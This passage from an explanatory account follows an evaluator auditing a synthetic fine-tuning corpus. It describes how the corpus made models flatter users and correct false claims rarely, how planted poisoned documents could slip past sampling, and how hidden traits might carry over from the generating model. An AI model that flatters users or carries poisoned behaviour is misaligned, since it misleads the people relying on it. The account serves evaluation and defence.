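The new corpus also makes the models flatter users more, which no requirement covered. The readers go back to the sample and find 400 conversations in which the user says something false. The assistant corrects the user in only 12. The evaluator adds a requirement that the assistant correct the user in at least half of such conversations, which the supplier can meet by adding about 125,000 conversations with corrections. Because unbalanced corrections taught Tülu 3 to deny true facts, the supplier also adds an equal number of conversations in which the user is right and the assistant agrees.

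Three final models train on the revised corpus. The evaluator repeats every test, since Abbaspour and colleagues warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties engineers have already verified. The tests use new prompts because the old ones guided the revision. All 15 runs so far took a little over 300 hours of computing in total.

The biology test is useless because none of the small models does better than chance, and a model of this size would probably fail whatever data it was trained on. For this hazard the evaluator has to rely on the classifier and a test of the full-size assistant. One fine-tuning run at 70 billion parameters would take about 1,500 hours of computing, so the evaluator asks the company to do one run and repeat all the tests before release.

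If somebody planted 250 harmful documents in the original corpus, there was a 47 percent chance that none appeared in the readers' sample, and the readers might not have recognised one that did. The model that wrote the conversations belongs to a different family from the assistant, which reduces the risk of hidden traits but doesn't rule it out. Flattery was found only because a standard test for it existed, and there may be other faults that nobody has written a test for.

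The evaluator approves the revised corpus for fine-tuning this family of models with the tested procedure, provided the full-size run gives similar results. The approval lapses if the company changes the base model, mixes in another dataset or lets customers train the assistant further.
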